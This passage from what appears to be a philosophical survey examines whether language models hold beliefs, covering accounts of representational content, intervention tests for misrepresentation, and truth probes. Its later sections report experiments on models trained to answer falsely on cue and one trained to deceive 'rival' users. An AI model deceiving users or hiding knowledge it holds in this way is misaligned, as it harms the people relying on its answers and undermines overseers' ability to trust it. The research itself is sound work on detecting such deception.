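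loss = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

A model that always assigned probability 1 to what the speaker said next would have a loss of zero, so training favours tracking the speaker over tracking the truth alone. The information the model needs to predict the speaker depends on where the false answers come from. In one version of the corpus, one speaker in twenty gets every question wrong and can be identified by his style. In the other, all the speakers give the same answer to each question, and on 50 of the questions that answer is wrong.

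| What the model can tell | Loss if some speakers are always wrong | Loss if some questions always get a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| The true answer | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| The true answer and the kind of speaker | 0 | 0.29 |
| The usual answer | 0.29 | 0 |
| The usual answer and the kind of speaker | 0 | 0 |

If some speakers are always wrong, a state that marks the true answer helps the model predict every text. When an unreliable speaker is talking, the model can reverse that answer. The state can't mean "what this speaker is about to say", because it marks the opposite of what the unreliable speaker will say. If everyone shares the same misconceptions, however, a state that marks the truth adds 0.29 bits per answer to the model's loss, and training will push the state towards the popular answer on those 50 questions.

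In both versions, the usual answer predicts at least as well as the true one. If a model has memorised the usual answer to every question, also knowing which answers are true doesn't improve its predictions. The truth becomes useful when there is no usual answer to memorise. Few people have written down whether 4,127 × 36 is more than 150,000, but a model that can do the multiplication can work out that it isn't and predict that most speakers would agree. Real training text contains unreliable speakers, shared misconceptions and many questions that come up only once, so we should expect some pressure towards truth and some towards popular opinion.

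The argument from the training objective is therefore hasty, since prediction can select for a state that tracks the truth. But the comparison with evolution is imperfect, because pre-training rewards a model for sharing a popular mistake, whereas a frog that eats pellets goes hungry however many other frogs do the same. On Shea's account, small dark things matter to the frog's success only because they are usually food, so F's content concerns food. For a model that only predicts text, the truth matters only because it affects what people write, so the same reasoning suggests that the state's content concerns what people write rather than the truth.

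The multiplication example makes this less clear. The corpus doesn't contain the answers, so the state can't be succeeding by tracking a popular one. Competence at multiplication means getting the right answer, so tracking what a competent person would write still means tracking the right answer. It is hard to explain the model's success on thousands of new problems without mentioning that its answers are correct. The case for a truth-tracking function is therefore stronger when a model works out answers than when it has absorbed them from other people.

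Coelho Mollo and Millière make a related suggestion about board games. A model that learns to predict legal moves in Othello does better if some of its states track the board, so prediction alone may give those states the function of representing it. Every move in a record of legal moves fits the position on the board, so the record contains nothing like a popular falsehood that could lead the model's states to track something else.

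### Tuning a model towards true answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière rest their main case on a later phase of training. Their title adapts an older puzzle about a learner who has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, so every word he looks up leads him only to more Chinese words. A language model that has received only text seems to be in the same position. In a later summary of their argument, they set two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and it must have persisted because carrying this information helped the system.

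Coelho Mollo and Millière think models meet the condition on information because people who live in the world wrote the text they are trained on. Similarly, most of us can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because others have told us about it. For the condition on history, they distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions it serves by doing so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers to the same prompt by norms such as honesty and harmlessness. Developers train another network to predict these preferences, then use its scores to adjust the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that because true answers earn better scores, the model acquires the ultimate function of producing them, and so misrepresents when it produces a false one.

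Williams reaches much the same conclusion and illustrates it with an example. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news has not yet spread and nobody has retrained the model. When asked for the capital, the model answers "Warsaw", which still correctly predicts what people write but is the wrong answer to the question. Williams argues that the model's training history determines which standard applies. The model has made a mistake if people have tuned it to give accurate answers, but not if it has only been pre-trained.

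Tuning a model to give true answers would make popular falsehoods errors, but only if the function it gives the model's answers also extends to the state that a probe reads. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that it does, because tuning preserves states that help the model give true answers. A state could gain this function even if pre-training first formed it for another purpose, just as feathers probably kept animals warm before any animal flew and now also have functions in flight. But if tuning changed only the style of the model's answers and made no use of the state, it would not give the state a new function.

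The raters pose a harder problem, because they can reward only what they take to be true. A rater who thinks that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will prefer an answer that says so. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the tuning as training models to "tell people what they want to hear". If so, truth has no more direct influence on tuning than it had on pre-training. True answers mostly satisfy raters, just as the small dark things a frog snaps at are mostly flies, but where the true answer and the satisfying one differ, tuning favours the satisfying one.

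The best defence is probably that raters approve of answers largely because the answers are true, so their truth helps explain why the model's habits lasted. Similarly, we say that a teacher who occasionally mistakes a fox for a dog can still teach a child the word "dog", because we know what she meant. Dretske could not appeal to her thoughts, but Coelho Mollo and Millière can, because they accept that models get their contents with human help. They argue that this help explains how the states came to mean something and doesn't cast doubt on whether they do.

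Some training depends less on anyone's opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent robot-control systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and records of physical actions. Some of these systems' internal states persist because they help to choose actions that have the intended effect. By contrast, an earlier system called SayCan attached an already trained language model to a robot, and the robot's successes and failures never changed the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the language model gained no new contents from having a body. On their account, having a body or a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent the world.

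### Learning within a prompt

A model can also learn a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a model several colour names with their mixtures of red, green and blue, then asked for the mixture for a new name. Other researchers have found that this kind of learning resembles a step of training carried out within the model's activations. Since the right answer depends on the colours themselves, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that the model acquires a function that involves the world and loses it when the text ends.

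This is the weakest of the three proposals. The examples in the prompt show the model what to do, but nothing rewards or penalises its answer, so success does not explain why any state persists. The standard also seems to come from whoever wrote the prompt. If every example gave the wrong mixture by a consistent rule, the task would be to follow that rule, and a correct answer would count as a failure. A long conversation in which a user corrects the model's mistakes would be closer to what Shea means by learning from feedback, if the corrections changed what the model did afterwards.

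### A system without a history

Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment (1987) challenges every account on which content depends on a history of selection or learning. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also rearranges the tree's molecules into an exact copy of him. The copy, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and carries on writing his essays. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on these accounts he has no beliefs, even if he says that the pharmacy shuts at six and hurries to get there in time.

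Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman has no beliefs. Many biological categories depend on history, and Swampman's heart doesn't have the function of pumping blood either, though it pumps well. Similarly, a banknote printed by anyone but the issuing bank is a forgery, even if no test can distinguish it from a real one. This position is consistent but uncomfortable, because Davidson's friends would correctly predict what Swampman does by attributing beliefs to him.

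*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) sets out a milder reply, which draws on Shea. A system's states can come to represent things once it interacts with its surroundings, learns from feedback and settles into patterns of success and failure, so Swampman would lack beliefs only for a while. The paper also points out that an account based on evolution alone has trouble explaining how language models could represent anything, since they did not evolve, and that functions can also come from learning and design.

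The Swampman case has a counterpart for language models. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a well-tuned chatbot. Every activation and probe output would be the same in both models, but on a purely historical account only the original would represent anything. Developers usually keep a model's weights fixed after release, so the duplicate might not acquire representations by learning, as Swampman would. It would be most likely to acquire them if people kept it running because its answers were useful, which resembles Shea's second process, a contribution to the system's own survival. On a historical account, then, researchers cannot settle what a model's activations represent by examining them alone, because they also need to know how the model was trained.

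*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that functions come from use instead. An AI system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function, even if it learned only to predict text. The function of a component of the chatbot is whatever it does to help, even if nobody knows about the component. Similarly, Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because minerals form tiny plates inside it, and forming the plates was the minerals' function although no Roman knew about them. On this account, the random duplicate has functions as soon as someone starts to use it. A component misrepresents if it is supposed to carry information about something and fails to do so.

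Basing content on deployment function suits engineers, who mostly want to know why a model fails at its current tasks, but it suits belief less well. One person might use a chatbot to check facts, and another to write speeches for a character who believes every popular myth. If content depends on use, the same activation could count as a mistake for one user and not for the other. But the content of a woman's belief that the pharmacy shuts at six doesn't depend on what other people want from her. A component's deployment function is what we need it to do, which may differ from how the model takes the world to be.

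Even if one of these accounts did settle what a state represents, the state might not be a belief. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that states with content do not require a mind, and give the example of some cells in the visual cortex, which represent edges without knowing anything about edges. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on their summary, noted that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour, and asked what the difference was. There may be little difference if the question is only whether the states have content.

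## How can a model's mistake be told apart from a probe's mistake?

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and both the model and a probe on its activations output "Sydney". The model may have a false belief, or the probe may be wrong, and the model's training history can't show which is true in this case. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations and see what happens to the answer.

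### Correcting an activation

Harding proposes a test of this kind. On her account, the activations that a model computes across all the inputs of a task represent a property Z if they meet three criteria:

- Information: the activations carry information about Z.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activation on some input to misrepresent Z.

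She takes these from philosophers' accounts of representation, including Shea's, and treats them as building blocks for a theory, not a complete definition. She also lets the researcher choose the task and the measure of a good output. This avoids the dispute over what training selects for, but a state can then be wrong only relative to a chosen task.

A successful probe is enough to meet the information criterion. To test for use, Harding removes the information from an activation and checks whether the output gets worse. To test for misrepresentation, she puts the correct information in and checks whether the output gets better. In her illustration, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes only the part of the activation that encodes the word's part of speech,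 so that it represents a noun. If the suspicion is right, BERT should now give a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

It is hard to say what "marks the word as a noun" means here, because it depends on how the later layers read the activation. We know every multiplication those layers perform, but this doesn't tell us which numbers they use as information about nouns. Harding's solution is to consider, for each property, the set of all probes that are plausible proxies for how the later layers could decode it. She provisionally suggests including only linear probes, because there is some evidence that models decode their own activations linearly, and leaving out any probe if a smaller one of the same type does at least as well. Nobody can train every probe in the set, so a researcher trains several and treats them as a sample.

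The test also needs a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Harding uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up the following over all the labels z:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(z) log₂ [p(z) / q(z)]

It is zero when p and q are the same. When p gives one label a probability of 1, it equals −log₂ of the probability that q gives that label.

Write a for an intervention, which turns the activation h(s) into an altered activation a(h(s)). Suppose the researcher wants the activation to convey the probabilities q about Z. The modify condition is that, for every successful probe g for Z in the set of stand-ins,

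D(q ‖ g(a(h(s)))) < D(q ‖ g(h(s)))

In words, the change must bring every stand-in's output closer to the target. The control condition protects everything else. For every other property Y, and every successful stand-in g for Y,

D(g(h(s)) ‖ g(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0

so the outputs of these other probes must hardly move. The same numbers carry information about many properties, and without this condition a change aimed at one of them might alter the answer by disturbing another.

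A modify intervention is a change that meets both conditions, and a correct intervention is a modify intervention whose target q is the truth about the input. Under Harding's definition, h(s) misrepresents Z if and only if a correct intervention improves the output in an expected way. The words "in an expected way" exclude improvements unrelated to Z.

No one can control for every property, so Harding recommends controlling for those that appear in some plausible rival explanation and keeping the change to the activation as small as possible. She also suggests building the control into the search, by adjusting the activation in small steps that lower the loss of the probe for Z and adding a penalty whenever another probe's output changes.

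### Four explanations of "Sydney"

Let Z be the capital of the country in the question, with Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne as the labels. Suppose a probe assigns 0.7 to Sydney, 0.2 to Canberra and 0.1 to Melbourne. The true probability of Canberra is 1, so the divergence is −log₂ 0.2, or about 2.3 bits. The researcher alters the activation until the probe assigns 0.9 to Canberra, which reduces the divergence to about 0.15 bits. She also checks that the outputs of other probes stay the same, including a probe for the city people mention most often in connection with Australia.

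If the state was wrong and the later layers used it, the model should now answer "Canberra". In that case, the mistake was the model's, and the probe decoded the state correctly.

Alternatively, the state may have been right all along, with the error entering later. Good probes would then have output "Canberra" before any change, so there would be almost nothing to correct, and moving the probe from 0.9 to 0.95 should leave the answer at "Sydney". In an intermediate case, the later layers weigh a weak but correct state against the familiarity of "Sydney". Strengthening the state could then change the answer to "Canberra", and Harding's definition would count the state as a misrepresentation even though it favoured the right city. That classification is reasonable if the state is something like a credence, which can be too low, but not if it is all-or-nothing.

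If the probe misread the state, the researcher will change the probe's output, but the intervention will probably miss whatever the later layers respond to, and the model's answer will stay the same. To reduce this risk, Harding requires the intervention to change every probe's output, and disagreement among the probes would be a warning. But if the probes all share a false assumption, such as linearity, they may all be wrong.

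If the model has no state for capitals, correcting the probe's output should not help either. But it can appear to, because adding a large enough vector can make almost any model say "Canberra", even one with no record of capitals. The vector may simply make that word more likely. The control condition should rule this out, but the obvious property to hold fixed is the word the model is about to produce, which the intervention is meant to change. Intervening at an earlier layer helps, since the model may not have selected a word yet. However, Harding notes that back-up mechanisms are more likely to cancel the change when more layers remain.

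When a correction fails to improve the answer, three of the four explanations remain possible. To narrow them down, the researcher runs a second experiment, using the same method on questions the model gets right to push its state towards a wrong answer, for example from Paris to Lyon when the question is about France.

| What is the case | Probe's output for Australia | Answer after a correction | Answer about France after a push towards Lyon |
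|---|---|---|---|
| The state is wrong | Sydney | Canberra | Lyon |
| The state is right, but the answer departs from it | Canberra | Sydney | Lyon |
| The probe misreads the state | Either | Sydney | Paris |
| There is no such state | Either | Sydney | Paris |

The bottom two rows differ only in what a better probe would find, so a researcher can become confident that a state is absent only after repeatedly failing to find it.

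A push towards Lyon is similar to the test in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which restates Harding's criteria but defines misrepresentation differently. In this test, a researcher copies information from an input that has a property into the activation for an input that lacks it. The property is misrepresentable if this predictably makes the model mistake the second input for one with the property. The experiment shows that a state can be wrong, because the researcher makes it wrong, but it doesn't show whether a mistake the model makes unaided, such as "Sydney", comes from a wrong state.

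Researchers often make these changes by copying activations from another input, but Harding objects to relying on this method. To correct the state for Australia, a researcher would need an activation from a question that differs from the original only in which capital is the answer, and no such question exists. She could use a rephrased question that the model answers correctly, but this would show how the model behaves with another question's activation, which may differ from how it would behave if it had represented the capital correctly. She would also have to assume that the copied activation represented the capital correctly.

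Any alteration may also produce an activation that the model would never compute. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this happens often across a wide range of methods. Disruption alone would be unlikely to change "Sydney" to "Canberra" specifically, so the problem is probably bigger for failed corrections than for successful ones.

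### Is a separate criterion for error redundant?

Herrmann and Levinstein match Harding's information criterion with their standard of accuracy, and her use criterion with their own. They consider her third criterion, misrepresentation, redundant for their purposes, because a model that represents truth can always misrepresent a claim by giving it the wrong truth value. They add that a researcher who tests for use will be switching truth values anyway, and will see the effects.

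The conditional is correct, but it assumes that the model already represents truth, which is a large part of what their standards are supposed to establish. The invented state that could mean either "true" or "widely asserted" matched the truth often enough to count as accurate. If the model relies on that state to answer questions, switching it will make the answers worse, so it appears to pass the test for use as well. It would get both results with either meaning.

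Herrmann and Levinstein could reply that Harding's criterion doesn't settle the matter either. They would be largely right, and Harding acknowledges that her criteria do little to explain how a state gets one content and not another. A correct intervention needs a true label, so the researcher has to choose the property beforehand. Suppose the researcher switches the state for the sentence about the Great Wall of China from "true" to "false", and the model stops claiming that the wall is visible from the Moon. This improvement suggests that the state had misrepresented the sentence's truth, but the answer would also improve if the state marked popularity and the model repeated popular claims.

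The control condition gives Harding an advantage here because it requires the researcher to change the truth probes' output without changing the popularity probes' output. If the researcher can do this and the model then denies the myth, that is good evidence that the activations represent truth separately from popularity. If every change to one output also changes the other, Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which property the activations represent. The answer also depends on the task, because if the task is to predict what people write, denying the myth makes the output worse, and by that measure the state for the Great Wall contained no error.

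*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes a different approach and judges misrepresentation by a state's role in a larger computation. It considers a network whose task involves judging whether two things are the same, such as whether two faces have the same expression. A simple algorithm describes the network's workings almost perfectly, and one part of the algorithm represents sameness. If the corresponding state takes the value "same" for two inputs that differ, it is natural to say that the network has misrepresented them, and the error may explain a wrong answer. This works well when no other algorithm fits nearly as well, but in the popularity case an algorithm that uses "widely asserted" would fit the state better than one that uses "true".

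Herrmann and Levinstein are right that misrepresentation is not an extra ability that a representation of truth might lack. Testing for misrepresentation is still useful because it focuses on inputs where the model goes wrong, whereas Harding suggests testing whether the model uses a representation on inputs where it succeeds. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy standard relies on settled questions that the model should get right, and they propose looking for systematically false beliefs only after finding a reliable method for true ones. That order is sensible, but truth and popularity differ only where people are mistaken or a fact is little known, so a researcher who leaves those cases until later may already have settled on a probe that tracks popularity.

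### Right information and wrong answers

In a 2023 preprint, Harding wrote that if we explain a model's behaviour by its representations, then "it is precisely misrepresentation" that explains its failures. In a revised version, Harding called misrepresentation only one source of failure. The weaker claim is right if a model can answer wrongly while a correct representation is available to it, and several experiments suggest that this happens.

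In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four models answer questions freely and trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was correct. The probes worked best on the tokens that contained the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut. At these tokens, the probe for one seven-billion-weight version of Mistral ranked a random correct answer to a trivia question above a random wrong one 85 per cent of the time. The best method using the model's own output probabilities did so 75 per cent of the time.

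Part of such a score may reflect the question rather than the model's knowledge. The probe reached 0.76 even at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, and it could have done so by recognising hard questions. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes a check that predicts one model's correctness from another model's activations on the same question. If these predict it as well as the model's own activations do, the probe may only be reading features of the question that any model could pick up.

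Orgad and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one, so the difficulty of the question could not help the probe. Its choices improved accuracy very little on questions that the model usually got right. The gains were much larger, between 30 and 40 percentage points in some cases, on certain questions where the model mostly gave a wrong answer, alternated between two answers or produced many different ones. The activations therefore contained information that distinguished the right answer, even though the model showed no preference for that answer.

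Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured the gap more carefully. For each question, they paired every correct answer with every plausible wrong one, and defined knowledge as the fraction of pairs in which a given score ranks the correct answer higher. They compared a linear probe's score with three scores based on the model's output probabilities. Two of these measured how likely the model was to produce the answer, and the third measured how likely it was to say "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it.

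The probe beat all three output scores in all 12 combinations of model and subject. Its relative advantage over the best of them averaged 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced the correct answer once in 1,000 attempts. A probe that merely favoured likely answers could not have done this. If anything, training would have pushed it towards favouring likely answers, because its correct examples were the model's own top answers and its wrong ones came from random sampling.

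In one of their examples, Gemma was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. It gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The candidates included two correct answers and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The probability of producing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, the probability of saying "True" ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. But the probe's highest score, for "Volvo Buses", was only 0.465, and its score for "Volvo" was 0.080. If we counted only scores above 0.5 as beliefs, Gemma would have no belief about who makes the bus. The probe shows that the activations favour Volvo over BMW, which is weaker than showing that Gemma takes Volvo to be the maker.

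The practical gains were also modest. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. If the candidates had always included the correct answer, accuracy would have been 32.0 per cent, so the probe didn't rank a correct answer first on most of these questions. Gekhman and colleagues compare the hidden cases to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The comparison fits in that the models can recognise some answers they rarely produce, but a person trying to recall such a word can usually say that she knows it.

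Both studies compared probes with outputs but didn't change the activations. They therefore can't fully distinguish cases where the model had a correct state but failed to express it from cases where the probe combined scattered clues into an answer the model never had.

Sometimes the gap arises only because the model's threshold for answering yes is in the wrong place. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) followed the yes-or-no verdicts of five models from activation to answer, and found that the models lost the correct verdict at the last step. In one case, the model always scored YES above NO, and so always answered YES, but the margin tended to be larger when the right answer was yes. Fitting a single new threshold raised its performance to 81 per cent, so the information was already in the output scores and no probe was needed. A fixed shift of this kind can't explain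 Gekhman and colleagues' results, though, because their measure depends only on how answers are ranked, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking.

We rarely know why a model makes an ordinary error. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and Belrose avoided this problem by training models to give wrong answers on cue. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that linear probes could recover the correct answers from these models' activations even when the outputs were wrong. Because the cue causes the errors, ignorance is a poor explanation for them, and it becomes more likely that the probes were reading a correct internal state that the output didn't reflect.

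A model trained to err on cue might work out the right answer and then distort it, or it might go straight to the wrong answer while information about the right one remains unused in its activations. A researcher could distinguish these cases with a modify intervention. Suppose the model has learned to add one to every sum when the cue appears, so it answers 13 when the probe outputs 12. The researcher changes the activation until the probe outputs 20. If the model now answers 21, it was using the state the probe reads to produce its wrong answers. If it still answers 13, the probe had probably found information that the model was not using.

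## Does an accurate probe track truth, or something that goes with it?

Harding's interventions start from a probe that seems to read the right property, and researchers usually choose that probe by its accuracy. Accuracy is also the first of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards. On questions where we would expect a model to have true beliefs, the values decoded from it should be reasonably accurate. If the decoded states are on/off beliefs, many of them should be true. If they are credences, counting right answers isn't enough, because it treats 0.51 and 0.99 alike. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore ask for accuracy under a strictly proper scoring rule, with which a forecaster maximizes her expected score only by reporting the probability she really holds.

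The Brier score is the standard example. In the version Herrmann and Levinstein describe, a person who announces a credence of x in some claim receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Suppose a woman is 70 per cent confident that the pharmacy is open. If she announces x, she expects to receive

0.7[1 − (1 − x)²] + 0.3[1 − x²] = 0.79 − (x − 0.7)²

Her expected payment is highest, at 79 cents, when she announces x = 0.7. Announcing 1 would bring her 70 cents on average, and announcing 0.5 would bring 75. A simpler rule that paid x dollars if the pharmacy was open and 1 − x if it was shut would not be proper, because her expected payment would be 0.3 + 0.4x dollars, which is highest when she claims to be certain that it is open.

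For a language model, we use the rule only to grade the decoded values. A probe output of 0.9 scores 0.99 for "Paris is in France" and 0.19 for "Paris is in Japan." Herrmann and Levinstein suggest adding some questions nobody could answer, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, to check that the decoded credences show suitable uncertainty.

### Charity and reasonableness

Herrmann and Levinstein want representations that count as beliefs to be accurate because beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. If a model's internal representations of what is true were mostly wrong and its performance didn't suffer, something else would have to explain its success, and they see no use in calling those representations beliefs.

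They connect this with the principle of charity, which comes from work on how to interpret a speaker whose language we don't know. According to Donald Davidson, we have to begin by assuming that the speaker is mostly a "believer of truths", or we can't make sense of her beliefs. We start with simple matters, such as whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room. Once we know what her words mean, we can find that she is wrong about other things, such as monetary policy. For a language model, the equivalent starting point is a set of questions that its training text should have settled and whose answers the researcher knows.

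In the philosopher David Lewis's version of the principle, we should attribute to a person even the errors we would have made with the same evidence and training. This suggests that a model's decoded beliefs should be reasonable given what it has read, whether or not they are true. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this version may be more philosophically appealing. Developers control a model's evidence, so they could fill its training text with falsehoods. A model that drew sensible conclusions from them would still have beliefs, even if they were badly wrong.

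Herrmann and Levinstein give two reasons for judging a model's beliefs by their truth rather than their reasonableness. First, reasonableness is much harder to test, since it is difficult to say which identifiable falsehoods a model should believe after reading most of the good part of the internet. Second, they argue that true beliefs lead to success and merely reasonable ones don't. The first reason is convincing for ordinary models. The second depends on what counts as success, since pre-training also rewards models for reproducing popular mistakes. Herrmann and Levinstein do allow that reasonableness may be the better standard for models trained on specially prepared text.

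### Adding the word "not"

Researchers judged some of the first truth probes by accuracy alone. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reasoned that a model needs some notion of truth to predict what comes next. After "The sun orbits the Earth", the next sentence may well be about this being an old misconception, while after "The Earth orbits the sun" it is more likely to be about the other planets. They assembled 6,084 sentences on six subjects, including cities, companies and chemical elements. For most subjects, they took a true sentence from a reference table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made it false by swapping in a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34").

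Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on a language model's activations for sentences about five topics and tested it on a sixth. It classified between 71 and 83 per cent of sentences correctly on average, depending on the language model. The same kind of network trained on BERT's activations reached 54 per cent, so the wording of the sentences probably revealed little about their truth. They tested on a new topic each time because they wanted to extract the model's "internal belief", and the result looked like good evidence that they had.

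Almost none of their sentences contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes for a LLaMA model with 33 billion weights and tested them on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They first trained the probes only on affirmative sentences about other subjects. They then trained new ones on all the affirmative sentences, including those whose negations were in the test, and on 550 negated sentences about companies. The table gives the probes' accuracy, in percent, at three layers near the end of the model.

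| Test sentences | Negations in training | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | None | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts | None | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts | 550, about companies | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |

About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get a negated sentence wrong whenever it got the original right, and would score about 18 per cent. A probe that tracked truth should have scored about 82 per cent. The 37 per cent in the second row is closer to 18 than to 82, so the probes seem to have relied mostly on something that goes with truth only in affirmative sentences.

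The models might still have had a better state that the probes missed. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found one and explained why the earlier probes had failed. They describe the activation for a sentence as roughly

topic average + t·G + t·p·P

where t is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. G and P are directions in activation space. G points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. P points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

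In affirmative sentences, G and P always appear together, so a probe trained only on these finds something like G + P. In negated sentences, truth moves the activation along G − P instead. The gap between true and false negated sentences, as measured along the probe's direction, is then proportional to

(G + P)·(G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

If the two directions are equally long, the gap is zero and the probe performs at chance. If P is longer, the probe classifies negated sentences backwards, which would account for scores below 50 per cent.

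Training on both kinds of sentence separates the two directions. In an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA model, G ranked a random true sentence above a random false one 98 per cent of the time (an AUROC of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance). G also worked on German sentences and on sentences joined by "and" or "or", though the training data contained neither. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in Gemma and Mistral models. Their results largely answer the negation objection, at least for simple factual sentences.

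### Properties that accompany truth

Negation was easy to test because adding "not" to a sentence reverses its label. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that a probe might pick up, such as whether a sentence is true and easy to verify online, true and commonly believed, or accepted by the scientific community. A probe that detected any of these would have done very well on the original datasets.

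Negated sentences also help a little to test whether G tracks truth. Bürger and colleagues' data includes the true sentence that the Spanish word "dos" does not mean "enemy", which hardly anyone has ever written. If G tracked only how widely a sentence is asserted, it should miss this one, so its success with such sentences counts against that simplest alternative. But any Spanish speaker would agree with the sentence if asked, so negation can't separate truth from what people would accept.

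To separate truth from acceptance, a researcher needs sentences that are false but accepted, or true but not accepted, and she has to be sure of the labels. The sentences she can label with confidence are mostly ones that informed people already agree on, so she can't test a probe on a disputed claim such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", even though we would like to know whether a model believes it. Popular myths that scientists have refuted separate truth from common opinion but not from scientific consensus, because she relies on that consensus for her labels.

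Datasets often make it harder to tell truth from what goes with it. For their scientific facts, Azaria and Mitchell asked ChatGPT for facts "that are well known to humans", then for the opposite of each, so in this part of the data the true statements were almost always the well-known ones. The labels can also be wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann found among the facts the claim that humans have five senses, which isn't unambiguously true. A probe that tracks common belief would match the label on such a sentence, but a probe that tracks truth might not.

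### A model trained to answer falsely

A truth label can also coincide with something in the model's own behaviour. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied this in a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be either an ally or a rival asks for it. The user also supplies a code, such as K for 1 and L for 0, and the letters change on every trial so that no letter always goes with the same answer. Jayabahu rewarded a version of Gemma for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it answered falsely on every rival trial.

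On ally trials, the true value and the required answer are identical. A probe trained on these trials to predict the truth is therefore the same as one trained to predict the required answer, which Jayabahu calls "perfect aliasing". On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must sum to 1. At the last layer, the probe's AUROC on rival trials, averaged over three training runs, was 0.006 for truth and therefore 0.994 for the required answer.

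A linear probe could still recover the true value from the rival activations that gave the 0.006. When Jayabahu trained probes on ally and rival trials together, using the true value as the label, their AUROC on those activations was 1.000. The 0.006 therefore doesn't show that training had taught the model to hide the truth or stop representing it. The new probes had about 700 training examples, while those trained only on allies had about 350. Jayabahu ran no comparison with equal numbers, so we can't say how much of the gain came from separating the two labels. In the earlier layers, even the probe trained only on allies found the true value, and its ranking reversed only in later layers.

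Probes trained on allies don't always fail like this. For two other models, which learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the secret value, the AUROCs were 0.815 and 0.969. In a different experiment, Jayabahu gave one unchanged Llama model 14 variants of the instruction to deceive rivals. For one variant, a probe trained on that variant's ally trials and a probe trained under another instruction were both right on every ally trial in the test, but their AUROCs on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively. This is the clearest evidence against relying on accuracy alone.

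The better probes may not have been tracking truth in general. Because the prompt states the secret value, a probe might be reading a copy of it. Jayabahu tested this with prompts from which the model had to work out the value, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both kinds of trial was no better than guessing up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, which suggests that it was reading the result of a computation. However, none of the models deceived rivals reliably in this version. The direction learned from mixed training data in the original game worked well there, but when applied unchanged to this closely related game, its AUROC was as low as 0.282, which is worse than chance.

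Jayabahu also steered the models along the recovered direction. On the Gemma model that always deceived rivals, this made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation. Steering had more effect on a Gemma model that was instructed but not trained to deceive. At layer 32, on trials where the secret value was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 37 to 52 per cent depending on the amount of steering. With the direction from the ally-only probe, it ranged from 16 to 93 per cent, although that probe was much worse at ranking the truth on rival trials.

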